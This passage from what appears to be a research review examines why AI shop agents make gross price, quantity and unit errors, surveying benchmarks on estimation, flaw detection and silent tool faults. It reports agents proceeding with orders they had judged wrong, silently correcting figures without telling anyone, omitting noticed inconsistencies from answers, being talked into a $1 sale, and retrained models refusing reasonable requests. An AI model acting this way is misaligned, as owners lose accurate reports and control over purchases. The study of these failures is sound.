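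This is a good argument for outside checks on errors that depend on a current price, like the $60 tungsten cube. The argument is weaker for a $12 laptop, since a model with ordinary general knowledge already has most of the evidence it needs. Software checks also have gaps. Besanson's gate missed every silent change of unit because it had no rule for them, and few programmers would think to write a rule against buying eggs for a café with no stove.

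### The predictions

Four tests can help tell these explanations apart: how well the model estimates in a fresh conversation, whether it notices errors unprompted, what it does after it notices one, and whether newer generations do better. Few authors make predictions about shops, so most of the table's entries are inferences from their premises.

| Test | Missing knowledge | Unused knowledge | A passing weakness | Misplaced duty |
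|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation without context | Often wrong by a factor of ten or more | Usually the right order of magnitude | Poor in old models, good in new ones | Can be good without preventing errors |
| Unprompted detection | Rare, and a request to check adds little | Rare, but much more common when the prompt asks for a check or allows refusal | More common with each generation | Possible if the evidence is in the text, near zero if it isn't |
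| Action after detection | Usually sensible, since only the figure was missing | The model often goes ahead anyway or quietly swaps in its own guess | More sensible with each generation | Too unreliable to go without enforcement |
| Trend across generations | Slow improvement, more in calculation than in sense of size | Little change until training rewards objections | Clear improvement on all three tests | Flat wherever the evidence stays out of view |

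Unprompted detection is the test closest to what a shop needs, but a low score alone is weak evidence about the cause, because all four explanations allow for one. Estimation is better for distinguishing missing knowledge from unused knowledge. Action after detection matters most for unused knowledge, because an agent that spots the problem and carries on can't lack the relevant fact. In an example from *Anchor* (2026), GPT-5.5 worked out that existing stock covered the only order it should accept, then created a purchase order anyway. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, cite both the test-taking and the helpfulness explanations for such behaviour, but didn't design their study to test either.

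### Where the explanations conflict

Missing knowledge and unused knowledge can't both explain an error in the same number, because the model either could have given a rough price for tungsten or it couldn't. Both probably explain some of the errors across a whole shop, since a model may be able to give the price of a Cybertruck but not even a rough wholesale price for nitrile gloves.

Unused knowledge and misplaced duty are compatible explanations. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated market, sets suppliers' prices in fixed code because a persuasive agent could talk a model into selling below its own price floor. A shop owner could set prices in code for the same reason. The disagreement is over whether the problem is permanent. If training causes the deference, different training might correct it. After Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 illogical requests paired with clear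 refusals, its refusal rate on similar requests about cancer drugs rose from 12 to 100 per cent. However, the retrained model complied with only 15 of 20 logical requests, so this training may also make a model refuse reasonable requests.

The two explanations that conflict most are passing weakness and misplaced duty, and which one is right depends partly on the agent's tools. If the agent can open the supplier's record and see the date, a better model may learn to check it, as *RetailBench* suggests, but a better model won't help if the software never shows the date.

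The missing-knowledge explanation would be hard to defend if the models that make gross errors in shops gave the right order of magnitude for the same goods in a fresh conversation. The unused-knowledge explanation would be hard to defend if models with good estimates kept missing the errors after the owner had told them to check and allowed them to refuse, because deference can't explain failing to find what they were asked to find. If several generations of models missed the same share of gross errors with the same tools and instructions, that would rule out the idea that the weakness is temporary.

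The misplaced duty explanation would be weakened if a model with ordinary tools looked up the missing record without being asked and stopped bad orders as reliably as software does. The test would also have to count false alarms, since an agent that blocked every order would never let a bad one through.

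## Do models know how large things are and what they cost?

Researchers have tested models' reference values by asking them about items ranging from jelly beans in a bucket to second-hand boats. The tests described here don't cover café napkins or tungsten cubes, so explanations of the errors in the shops have to rely on results for other goods, often from models that are now out of date.

### Fermi problems

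In *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021) turned Fermi problems into a test for language models. They collected 928 questions from quizzes, websites and olympiads, and generated 10,000 simpler ones from templates. One question asks how many litres of water a school uses each week. The reference solution multiplies 516 students by 18 litres a day by 7 days and gets 65,016 litres. Most schools close at weekends and the 18 litres is a guess, so marking an answer of 50,000 litres wrong would make no sense.

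The scoring therefore depends on the ratio between the model's answer A′ and the reference answer A:

score = max(0, 1 − ⅓ × |log₁₀(A′/A)|)

An answer of 50,000 litres scores 0.96. An answer of 650,160 litres is ten times too high, so the ratio is 10, its logarithm is 1 and the score is 1 − ⅓, or 0.67. An answer ten times too low gets the same score, and one that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more gets zero.

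In 2021, Kalyan and colleagues gave a Google model called T5 extra training on such problems. It scored 0.21 when it saw only the question, slightly worse than the 0.22 for answering "1,000" to every question. The best system scored 0.32, which means it was off by about two orders of magnitude on average.

One of T5's failures clearly comes from missing knowledge. Asked how many jelly beans fill a bucket, it correctly divided the volume of a bucket by the volume of a bean. But it gave the bucket a volume of 0.005 cubic feet, about 140 millilitres, and concluded that ten beans would fill it. The reference answer is about 5,600. On another question, T5 scored 0.98 by luck. It estimated the number of people in the air over Europe with a meaningless calculation, multiplying 10,000 people by 10 "stations". A good answer to a single question is therefore weak evidence of knowledge.

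Those scores are out of date. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, gave 556 of the same questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, which scored between 0.40 and 0.50 across models and prompts. Even a score of 0.50 means the answers were off by an average of at least 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 30. Newer models have since replaced all three.

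Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) report the most recent results in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They put 529 of the questions to 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and counted an answer as right if it was within a factor of about 3 (half an order of magnitude). The models were right 12 to 34 per cent of the time and wrong by a factor of more than 100 between 30 and 63 per cent of the time. The median error across all the answers was a factor of about 72 (1.86 orders of magnitude).

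The models mostly repeated their mistakes, whereas occasional slips would have produced good answers on some attempts at a question and bad ones on others. Each model answered each question about 350 times. In a typical model, about 91 per cent of the variation in error came from differences between questions, so averaging many answers from one model barely helped. Different models also tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. Missing knowledge would produce this pattern, but so would an ambiguous question, a slip that the model makes every time or a wrong reference answer. An audit flagged possible errors in 5.5 per cent of the reference answers, too few to be the main cause.

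All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about two million. Each time the true answer rose by one order of magnitude, their error shifted by 0.21 to 0.48 of an order. The shift would be a full order for a model that gave the same answer to every question, so the 15 models had partial knowledge of size. Most numbers in a small shop are far below two million, in the range that the models overestimate. A model with the smallest shift and a typical crossover would overestimate a true value of 100 by a factor of about eight.

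Fortuna and Bertalanič also asked models 15 questions about how many objects a container holds, a task similar to judging whether a delivery will fit in a refrigerator. The models answered between 3 and 67 per cent of the questions correctly, and all of them tended to guess too high. Fifteen questions are too few to conclude much more.

These poor scores are weak evidence of how an agent running on a current model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would perform. Eleven of the 15 models are small by today's standards, with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Fortuna and Bertalanič also turned off the "thinking" modes in which models reason at length before answering. The questions are also more unusual than anything on an invoice, with answers ranging from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰.

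### How sure models are of their estimates

To sanity-check a number, an agent needs a reference value and has to judge how far the number can be from that value before it becomes suspicious.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested this by asking models for ranges as well as single figures. Their benchmark, FermiEval, uses questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and its answers are powers of ten. For example, it would take about 10¹³ pennies to cover Pennsylvania. Of the ranges given as 99 per cent certain, on average only about 65 in 100 contained the true answer.

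Asking for more certainty hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the true value 63 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for 90 per cent certainty, and 64 per cent when it asked for 99 per cent. The other main models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok. All three were cheap for their time, and newer models have replaced them.

An agent could flag any price outside its own 99 per cent range. If it were as overconfident about prices as these models were about Fermi problems, it would flag about 35 per cent of correct prices instead of 1 per cent, and few owners would tolerate that for long.

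Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model's ranges reflect only a narrow part of the possibilities consistent with what it has learned. The ranges would then leave out the extremes no matter how much certainty the prompt asked for. This is an assumption, though it fits the way the results level off.

They also corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, which works whether or not the tunnel theory is right. They took questions with known answers, measured how far each true answer lay outside the model's range, and found the distance that would have been enough for 99 per cent of those questions. They then extended both ends of every new range by that distance, and about 99 per cent of the new ranges contained the truth. A shop with good records of past prices could do the same, although using one distance for all goods would widen the range for a can of cola by as much as the range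 for a tungsten cube.

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, chose figures closer to business: 43 about salaries, 61 about company finances and 74 about health. They made each question by filtering a large dataset on random conditions. One asked for the average funding of non-technology companies outside the United States with more than ten employees. A model is unlikely to have read the answers anywhere, so it has to estimate them.

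The baseline was an estimate from five randomly drawn records, such as five job postings for salaries. Most of the models did about as well as this baseline or worse. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than the baseline for 74 per cent of the health figures, 51 per cent of the financial figures and 37 per cent of the salaries.

Estimating a salary less accurately than the average of five job postings isn't a gross error. Salaries for one kind of job are usually fairly similar, so five postings give a good average, and a model's estimate could be worse by only a few thousand dollars each time. The results on confidence are more relevant to a sanity check. The models were overconfident in their figures for companies and health but underconfident in those for salaries, so an owner couldn't fix the problem by telling an agent to be more cautious about everything.

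### Prices and wages

The most useful test of price knowledge was a by-product of *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training a model to predict prices from descriptions of Amazon products, used cars and boats. Some listings had absurd prices, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, judge whether each listing's price was reasonable, too high or too low. Claude rejected 16 gigabytes of computer memory for $3.28, a 2015 Chevrolet for $165 and a 2015 Mercedes for $1.

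People who didn't know Claude's verdicts then judged 341 Amazon listings and 153 car listings. Claude had accepted about half of these and rejected the rest. The raters agreed with Claude on 95 per cent of the Amazon listings and 94 per cent of the car listings.

In 23 of the 25 disagreements, Claude had accepted a price that the raters rejected. Accepted listings were much more common in the full data than in this half-and-half sample, so these misses matter more than the agreement rates suggest. On Amazon, the raters rejected 14 of the roughly 170 prices that Claude had accepted. At that rate, about 44,000 of the 530,000 Amazon listings that Claude kept would have bad prices. Claude caught about 99,000, so it would have missed about three bad prices in ten. For cars, the raters rejected 9 of about 76 accepted prices, and the same calculation suggests that Claude missed about four in five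 bad prices.

These estimates are rough because they rest on a few disagreements, and some of the cars Claude missed may have been cheap for their age. Still, Claude was much better at avoiding false alarms than at finding every bad price, even when the prompt asked it to look for them.

Nobody checked its verdicts on boats in the same way. One of the boats it rejected was new, 4.35 metres long and priced at €3,300, which doesn't look absurd for a boat that size.

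The team also had Claude estimate prices itself, after showing it hundreds or thousands of other listings with their prices. The table compares Claude's errors with those of Mistral-7B, a much smaller model that the team trained on the listings. It also gives an upper limit on the share of Claude's estimates that could have been ten times too high. A tenfold overestimate is an error of 900 per cent, so if the average error is 38.5 per cent, at most 38.5/900 of the estimates, or about 4 per cent, can be tenfold overestimates.

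| Goods | Average error, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average error, trained Mistral-7B | Most of Claude's estimates that could be ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 38.5% | 16.9% | 4% |
| Used boats | 30% | 21.2% | 3% |
| Used cars | 275% | 6.3% | 31% |

The averages are much less informative about underestimates, because an estimate ten times too low is only a 90 per cent error. Given the average error on Amazon products, up to 43 per cent of the estimates could have been that low.

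The average error for cars was as high as 275 per cent partly because errors were measured as percentages. A positive estimate can't be more than 100 per cent too low, so large overestimates must have raised the average. These were probably for cheap cars, since the errors added up to only 53 per cent of the cars' total price. Valuing a $500 wreck at $5,000 is a 900 per cent error, but the $4,500 difference is smaller than the $6,000 difference from a 20 per cent error on a $30,000 truck.

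Claude had already removed the prices it found unreasonable, which probably made the remaining ones easier for it. But some of the listings were five to ten years old, which could count against a model that sensibly gave a more recent price.

More recent work on prices has mostly tried to improve the estimates. In *From Critic to Confidence*, Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models on about 16,000 appliance listings from Amazon. The training substantially reduced the models' average error and produced a confidence score that matched the actual errors better than the confidence the models expressed in words.

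One version of the training rewarded the models according to their error in dollars, so a $30 error earned almost nothing whether the item cost $5 or $500. For a sanity check, the ratio of the estimate to the price matters more, because an estimate of $35 for a $5 part is seven times the actual price, while $530 for a $500 dishwasher is close enough.

A business can also rely less on the model's memory. Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LLP*, describe a pricing system from Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu. The system looks up comparable products, suggests a price based on them and discards low-confidence suggestions.

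When models get wages wrong, their figures may reflect real pay for a different group of people. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared the salaries that four models gave to fictional workers with official US medians. The models ranked the occupations moderately well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. But their median salaries for chief executives were far too high. The overestimates ranged from 132 per cent for GPT-4 to 1,425 per cent for Gemini, whose figure was about 15 times the official median. These salaries may reflect the pay of people who head large listed companies, who get most of the press coverage, while most chief executives run smaller firms.

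None of these studies covers wholesale supplies, raw materials or building costs. This is a serious gap because an agent running a café buys more from wholesalers than from Amazon, and people write much less about the price of a carton of gloves than the price of a laptop.

### Units and number formats

A model can have learned how big something is and still write the wrong number. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, tested this by writing the same quantities in several forms. A volume might appear as 0.75 litres or ¾ of a litre, a length as 2 metres or 200 centimetres, and 8,230 as 8.23 × 10³. The correct answer stays the same, so a model that can solve one version should be able to solve them all.

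The benchmark contains 3,600 word problems, or 8,600 prompts including the rewritten versions. Atta-Duncan tested five open-weight models on them: three versions of Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. With the numbers in their ordinary form, the models solved between 97 and nearly 100 per cent of the problems.

The models' low initial scores on scientific notation were mostly due to the marking software, which accepted an answer such as 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10⁴, although both mean 14,940. Mistral Small 4 was marked right on 5 out of 1,000 problems, and the best system on 347. When Atta-Duncan corrected for this, the scores rose to between 886 and 996. Most of the remaining failures came from the Qwen models, which often reached the length limit before finishing their answers. If a shop's software couldn't read an agent's number, it would probably reject the order, and somebody would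 notice.

Changing the units exposed real errors that software checking only the format would have missed. Mistral Small 4 got 98 per cent of the problems right when the units matched, but only 70 per cent when it had to convert them. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. The model correctly calculated a total of 3,630 centimetres but gave its answer as 3,630 metres, which would make each board 330 metres long.

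An inability to convert units doesn't explain these errors by Mistral Small 4. It got 98 per cent of answers right when a problem required it to convert several volumes and add them up, but 61 per cent when a problem asked for a fraction of a container's capacity. Its answers were typically 11 tokens long. The Qwen models wrote between 168 and 205 tokens per answer and got more than 99 per cent of the conversion problems right. Writing out the conversion may have helped them, though the models differ in many other ways.

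Unit errors also affected *OpenEstimate*. Renda and colleagues dropped a sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, from most of their analysis because the model misread the units and had an average error orders of magnitude larger than the others'. For some estimates, models had to enter the natural logarithm of an amount, so $30 became 3.4, and the instructions warn against entering the amount itself. A model that entered 30 would be estimating about $10 trillion, even if it knew the item cost $30.

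Simple arithmetic seems to be less of a problem. Rahman and Mishra gave five models 25 basic calculations around the start of 2025, and the lowest score was 86 per cent. They had excluded three models that scored below 80 per cent in a preliminary test. OpenAI's o1 scored highest of the five over the whole test, but newer models have since replaced it. None of these problems tested knowledge of physical objects.

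### How much ignorance can explain

A rough reference value is enough to catch most gross errors. Suppose an agent is about to list a $600 laptop for $60. If the model's estimate of the value is off by 40 per cent, about the average error of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Amazon products, it is either $360 or $840. That is 6 or 14 times the listed price, so the listing should look wrong in both cases. But if the estimate is 72 times too low, an error as large as the small models' median on Fermi problems, it is about $8, and a price of $60 would seem high.

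Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for tenfold errors in the prices of ordinary consumer goods, at least when the agent runs on a large commercial model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older than the models that ran Anthropic's and Andon Labs' shops, could tell that $1 was too little for a Mercedes. Yet Claude 4 Sonnet agreed to sell a Cybertruck for $1. One difference is that Vedula and colleagues had asked Claude to judge the price, while the customer in the shop had asked to buy the truck.

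Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for errors about specialised goods. It could also explain errors about goods whose prices have changed a great deal since the model was trained, such as tungsten. An agent that runs on a small model, which an owner might choose to save money, may not know even everyday quantities.

When an answer is off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000, it makes sense to check the units before concluding that the model lacks knowledge. Mistral Small 4 made hundreds of these errors on problems that stated every quantity it needed.

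Andon Labs could test its own agents for missing knowledge fairly easily, by asking the underlying model for typical prices and monthly quantities of the items in past orders, including the bad ones. The model shouldn't have access to the web or to the agent's notes, or the test would measure how well it looks things up. Prices would be easier to grade than quantities, because the model would need to know how many customers the café has to judge whether 6,000 napkins is too many.

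## Do models notice an impossible number without being asked?

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge prices, it recognized that $1 was too little for a Mercedes. In a shop, nobody asks the agent whether a price makes sense, so it has to make the comparison on its own. People often fail to do this too, even with numbers they understand.

### Thirty-one buses, remainder 12

In the early 1980s, a national assessment in the United States asked 13-year-olds how many army buses it takes to carry 1,128 soldiers if each bus holds 36. Dividing gives 31 full buses with 12 soldiers left over, so the army needs 32. Only 23 per cent of the pupils said 32, while 29 per cent answered "31 remainder 12". The pupils who gave a remainder could divide, and they surely knew that the number of buses has to be whole.

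*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1980 study in which researchers told first- and second-graders that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, then asked how old the captain was. About 78 per cent of the children gave an age they got by adding the two numbers or combining them in some other way.

Lieven Verschaffel, a co-author of that paper, has studied such answers since the 1990s. In one of his problems, Steve buys four planks, each 2.5 metres long, and needs to know how many 1-metre planks he can saw from them. The answer is 8, because each plank yields two 1-metre pieces and a leftover half metre, but multiplying 4 by 2.5 gives 10. Verschaffel and colleagues argue that pupils learn the "rules of the game", which are to find the numbers, pick an operation and calculate, without picturing the situation.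 This works on most school problems. The group also found teachers who approved of unrealistic answers.

A child who gives the captain's age may know that the answer makes no sense, but believe that every maths problem needs a number as its answer. A model trained on exam questions could have learned the same habit.

### Word problems with something wrong in them

Strohmaier and colleagues gave 287 word problems, including the captain and the planks, to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. They gave each problem five times and told the models only that they were solving a mathematical word problem. A researcher then read every answer, because the final number alone wouldn't show whether the model had noticed anything odd.

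The 27 nonsensical problems either lacked necessary information or described something impossible. The models declined to answer about a third of the time, mostly on problems like the captain's age. OpenAI's o3 solved every ordinary problem correctly, but it calculated answers to the nonsensical ones without comment 29 per cent of the time. Another 16 per cent of the time, it commented on the problem but still calculated an answer. When GPT-4.1 found that a girl had −3 peaches, it called this unusual and carried on.

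One problem given to o3 described a harvest season of 1,181 weeks, or almost 23 years, which a sanity check should catch. The model multiplied the 1,181 weeks by savings of $275 a week and reported a total of $324,775, without remarking on the length of the season.

Some of these absurd problems came from ordinary test sets. Strohmaier and colleagues drew 100 problems at random from SVAMP, a popular collection, and found that 9 were nonsensical and another 17 were unrealistic but solvable. The usual scoring checks only the final number, so a model gets credit for calculating an answer even when the premise is absurd. That supports the idea that models learn from tests not to object, although newer models have since replaced all five models.

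In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,129 flawed copies of solvable problems, changing one value or premise in each to make the situation impossible. Yang and Wang built their impossible engineering problems in a similar way. In one original problem, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two-thirds on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives his daughter $700. He has $2,000 after rent, $1,500 after the donation and $800 after the gift. In the flawed copy, he donates three-quarters of the rest, which leaves $500, so he has −$200 after giving his daughter $700.

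The twin problem isn't strictly impossible, since Zaid could borrow $200, but his salary doesn't cover his expenses. An agent working with a budget should report that shortfall rather than give −200 as its final answer.

A second model, DeepSeek-V3, gave each response a full point for explaining the flaw and suggesting a valid fix, half a point for a vague or partial explanation, and nothing for missing the flaw. Of the 19 models tested, Grok-3 had the highest average score at 0.89, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 0.82. GPT-4o scored 0.61, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.54 and the small Llama 3.1 8B 0.22. Their developers have since released newer models.

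Models that were good at maths could still miss impossible numbers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialist maths model, solved 89 per cent of the original problems but scored only 0.27 on the twins. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.62, when Ma and colleagues counted only the twins whose originals it could solve.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, sometimes failed differently, by getting stuck. One response to Zaid's problem contained more than 14,000 tokens of apologies and new attempts. When an agent is processing an invoice, this kind of failure would at least prevent it from making the payment.

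The medical evidence is harder to interpret. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite medical questions that a model had answered correctly, over several rounds if necessary, until the model got them wrong. One of the six rewriting methods was to add something physiologically impossible, such as a reading that no living patient could have. On exam questions, the median model changed 94 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones. The average for open-ended health conversations was 76 per cent.

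Those figures also cover other tricks, such as distracting stories and misleading hints. Pan and colleagues call the impossible values highly effective at fooling models, but the totals don't measure how often a model overlooks one when nothing else is wrong. The models tested, including o3 and GPT-4o, are also out of date.

### What a warning changes

A smaller version of the maths test compared how often models notice a flaw unprompted with how often they recognise one when asked. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems*, gave models 60 absurd statements and asked about them directly. Half contained impossible assumptions and half misused units, for example by giving a length in grams. GPT-3.5 recognised 93 per cent of the impossible assumptions and all the misused units, but when solving 150 flawed problems it noticed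 only 33 per cent of the flaws. GPT-4 recognised at least 97 per cent of each kind of statement and noticed 75 per cent of the flaws in the problems.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers had edited the problems to make the flaws less obvious. Still, a gap as large as GPT-3.5's is hard to explain by missing knowledge alone.

Telling GPT-3.5 to criticise each question before calculating raised its detection rate to 88 per cent. It also made the model far more suspicious of sound problems, as its F1 score shows. This score combines the number of flaws caught (C), flaws missed (M) and false alarms (A):

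F1 = 2C / (2C + M + A)

With the instruction, GPT-3.5 caught 132 flaws, missed 18 and had an F1 score of 0.75, which implies it wrongly rejected about 70 of the 150 sound problems. The same calculation gives about 3 false alarms without the instruction. GPT-4 handled the instruction much better, catching 142 flaws instead of 112 while its false alarms rose from about 7 to 16. Both models are now obsolete, but the number of false alarms the instruction added clearly depended on the model.

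Li, Li and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (May 2025). They planted errors in 1,200 maths problems and gave each flawed problem to 15 models twice, once as it stood and once with an instruction to check for errors. In one problem, 10 per cent of a library's 50 books are in German, but a later sentence gives the share as 20 per cent. The table gives the percentage of flaws that six of the models pointed out.

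| Model | No warning | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 69% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran Anthropic's first shop, pointed out about a third of the flaws without a warning and about twice as many with one, as the unused-knowledge explanation predicts. But deference can't explain why the models missed between about a fifth and two-fifths of the flaws even when told to look.

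The 4 per cent for o4-mini probably understates how often it noticed a flaw. Li and colleagues counted a flaw only if the answer mentioned it, and they found that some reasoning models caught inconsistencies while thinking but left them out of the answer. On the easier problems, o4-mini's responses were 2.4 times as long when there was a flaw, so the contradiction had some effect on it. The study didn't count false alarms, so the table doesn't show how many came with the extra detection.

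False alarms matter in a shop because most of its numbers are right. Sakamoto, Sugawara and Aizawa (2025), in *Development of Numerical Error Detection Tasks to Analyze the Numerical Capabilities*, measured false alarms in both people and models. They took 5,000 passages from sources such as news headlines, Wikipedia and financial tweets, and made a copy of each with one wrong number. Such an error could change a dinner reservation from 10 people to 100. They then asked whether a particular number was wrong, so the study tested prompted detection.

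GPT-4 was right 74 per cent of the time, and people were right 78 per cent of the time. GPT-4 caught more of the errors (74 per cent, against 64 per cent for people), but it also rejected more of the correct numbers (26 per cent, against 7 per cent for people).

If an agent with GPT-4's detection and false-alarm rates read 10,000 prices and quantities, 100 of them wrong, it would catch 74 of the errors and wrongly flag about 2,600 correct numbers. People would catch 64 and wrongly flag about 700. Half the numbers in the test were wrong, which probably made both GPT-4 and people more suspicious than they would be in practice. About 30 per cent of the planted errors were too slight or too specialised for people to spot. Detection was much better when a number was wrong by a factor of 100 or 1,000. The models tested date from January 2024 and are now out of date.

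*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026), a newer test that is closer to shopping, gave 11 models 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of products, books, films, news and local businesses. For example, a customer asks for a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list type sizes. Without being warned about flaws, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each pointed out 60 per cent of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out 58 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, and GPT-5.5 had replaced Gemini in the Stockholm café by June 2026, though stronger models have since come out. When the three models noticed a flaw, they usually identified it correctly and responded sensibly, so their main difficulty was noticing it.

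Seven of the 11 models scored between 58 and 60 per cent, which is surprisingly close for models from five companies. This is possibly because many of the requests contain a "flaw" that hardly any model treats as one. The models did worst on requests that left out information, but a shopper who asks a vague question may be happy with a few suggestions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the requests, which could have affected their scores. A missing type size is a different problem from an impossible price, so the scores may not show how well the models notice gross errors.

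### Accepting, correcting and questioning

A model given a wrong number can accept it, correct it without saying so, or question it. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) give an example of each in *Fragile Thoughts*. They showed 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school maths problem, sometimes with a mistake in them, and asked the models to finish it.

GPT-4o-mini received a solution that added 42 buttons to 14 and got 54. It accepted the 54, halved it and answered 27 instead of 28. Mistral Large and Gemini 3 Flash received a solution in which $40 minus $7 came to $89, and both reached the right total. Mistral Large began by proposing to review the solution for mistakes and worked out the correct $33, but never said which figure was wrong. Gemini told the user that the $89 was a typo. The two models would get the same score on a test that grades only the final answer.

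Other solutions contained a switched unit. In one problem, Larry jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days, and the model must find the total in hours. The correct solution gives 240 minutes, then 4 hours. The altered one gives 14,400 seconds, which is the same length of time, and the model has to finish from there. With the switched units, accuracy fell from 97 to 77 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, from 99 to 91 for GPT-5.2 and from 100 to 98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these three drops, only GPT-4o-mini's was statistically significant.

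These results are weaker evidence about gross errors than the drop in accuracy suggests. The switched value is still true, and many of the questions don't specify a unit for the answer. A model that answers "How long will it take?" in seconds may be marked wrong without having made a mistake. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Different tests treat silent correction very differently, so a score means little without the marking rule:

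| Test | Accepts the number | Silently corrects it | Questions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aravindan and Kejriwal | Wrong | Right | Right, if the final answer is correct |
| Li and colleagues | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Ma and colleagues, 2024 version | Missed | Detected | Detected |

In a purchase, silent correction is helpful when the records already contain the right value and nobody else is relying on the wrong one. Suppose a supplier quotes 12 cases at $18 each and gives the total as $2,160, when it should be $216. An agent that is only comparing quotes can use $216 without reporting the error.

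The same correction causes trouble if the $2,160 is on an invoice. If the agent pays $216 without explanation, the supplier's books will still show $1,944 owed, and the owner may not find out until a reminder arrives. The agent needs to tell the supplier why it paid less, or ask for a new invoice.

Silent correction is most dangerous when a number could plausibly be corrected in more than one way. Suppose the owner of a café that uses 1 kg of coffee beans a day asks an agent to order 500 kg. That would last more than 16 months, and the beans would go stale long before then. The owner might have meant 50 kg or 5 kg, or might want the full 500 kg after agreeing to supply several other cafés. If the agent orders 5 kg and reports only that the order went through, the café will run out within a week, and the owner will have no reason to expect it.

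A silent correction also leaves the source of the error in place. If a stock database gives costs in cents and the agent converts them without making a note, it has to notice the problem again once the conversation no longer fits in its context window.

### Wrong data with no error message

In the tests so far, the flaw was in the question, but an agent gets most of its numbers from tools. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested what happens when a tool returns bad data. They recorded an agent doing a task with working tools, then ran the task again with one of the tool's responses changed. Some changes were visible faults, such as a timeout, an error message or a renamed field. Others were silent, with the tool returning old data, data that contradicted another tool's, an answer to a different question, or nothing.

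There were 40 scenarios of each kind. Passing one with a silent fault required a step such as pointing out that the data was old or that two sources disagreed.

| Model running the agent | Visible faults passed, of 40 | Silent faults passed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 |

(Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same totals with two different kinds of agent software.)

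Three of the four models handled almost every visible fault but did much worse on silent faults, which came with no warning. Mazumder and Lia wrote the silent scenarios themselves, with only ten for each type of fault, and describe the findings as a hypothesis. When they published in July 2026, every model except DeepSeek's was at least a year old.

In one scenario, a user asks for the latest figure for India's population and the tool returns 1.21 billion, from the 2011 census. The current figure is about 1.43 billion. Gemini and Llama presented the census figure as current. DeepSeek told the user that it was out of date and added a newer estimate, while GPT-4.1 mini gave a figure for 2024. Checking whether the number was plausible wouldn't have helped, because 1.21 billion is only 15 per cent too low. As with the $60 tungsten cube, the problem was the date, but here the tool's response included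 the year.

If a shop's stock query fails and returns an empty result, an agent could easily conclude, wrongly, that there are no gloves left and order another 3,000. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama each passed only one of the ten scenarios with an empty result.

A model's ability to notice a fault can also depend heavily on the kind of fault. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (2026), Chen and Arifuzzaman had agents prepare messy data for analysis. They scored separately whether the data came out right and whether the agent mentioned the traps in it. One file listed all the companies in the S&P 500 stock index on a single line for each date. An agent that read only the first name on each line would produce a normal-looking table that tracked one company instead of the whole index.

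Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed none of 19 unit traps, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 missed one. This is encouraging, but the benchmark lists a unit trap for only one of its ten task groups. That group uses public climate records, which the models may have known from training. In some of the 19 runs, the prompt probably also named the trap.

When no prompt named the traps, Haiku mentioned 57 per cent of them on its own and 74 per cent with software that made it plan its work first and then checked the result. The software added no information about the particular traps, so Haiku must have been able to find some of those it had missed without it.

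When the documentation described a different format from the one in the file, Claude Sonnet missed 18 of 19 mismatches and Claude Haiku missed all 18. A supplier could create a similar mismatch by changing its order form from single bags to pallets without updating the help page. An agent that wanted 25 bags and followed the help page would then enter 25 and receive 25 pallets.

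## What agents do after they notice or check

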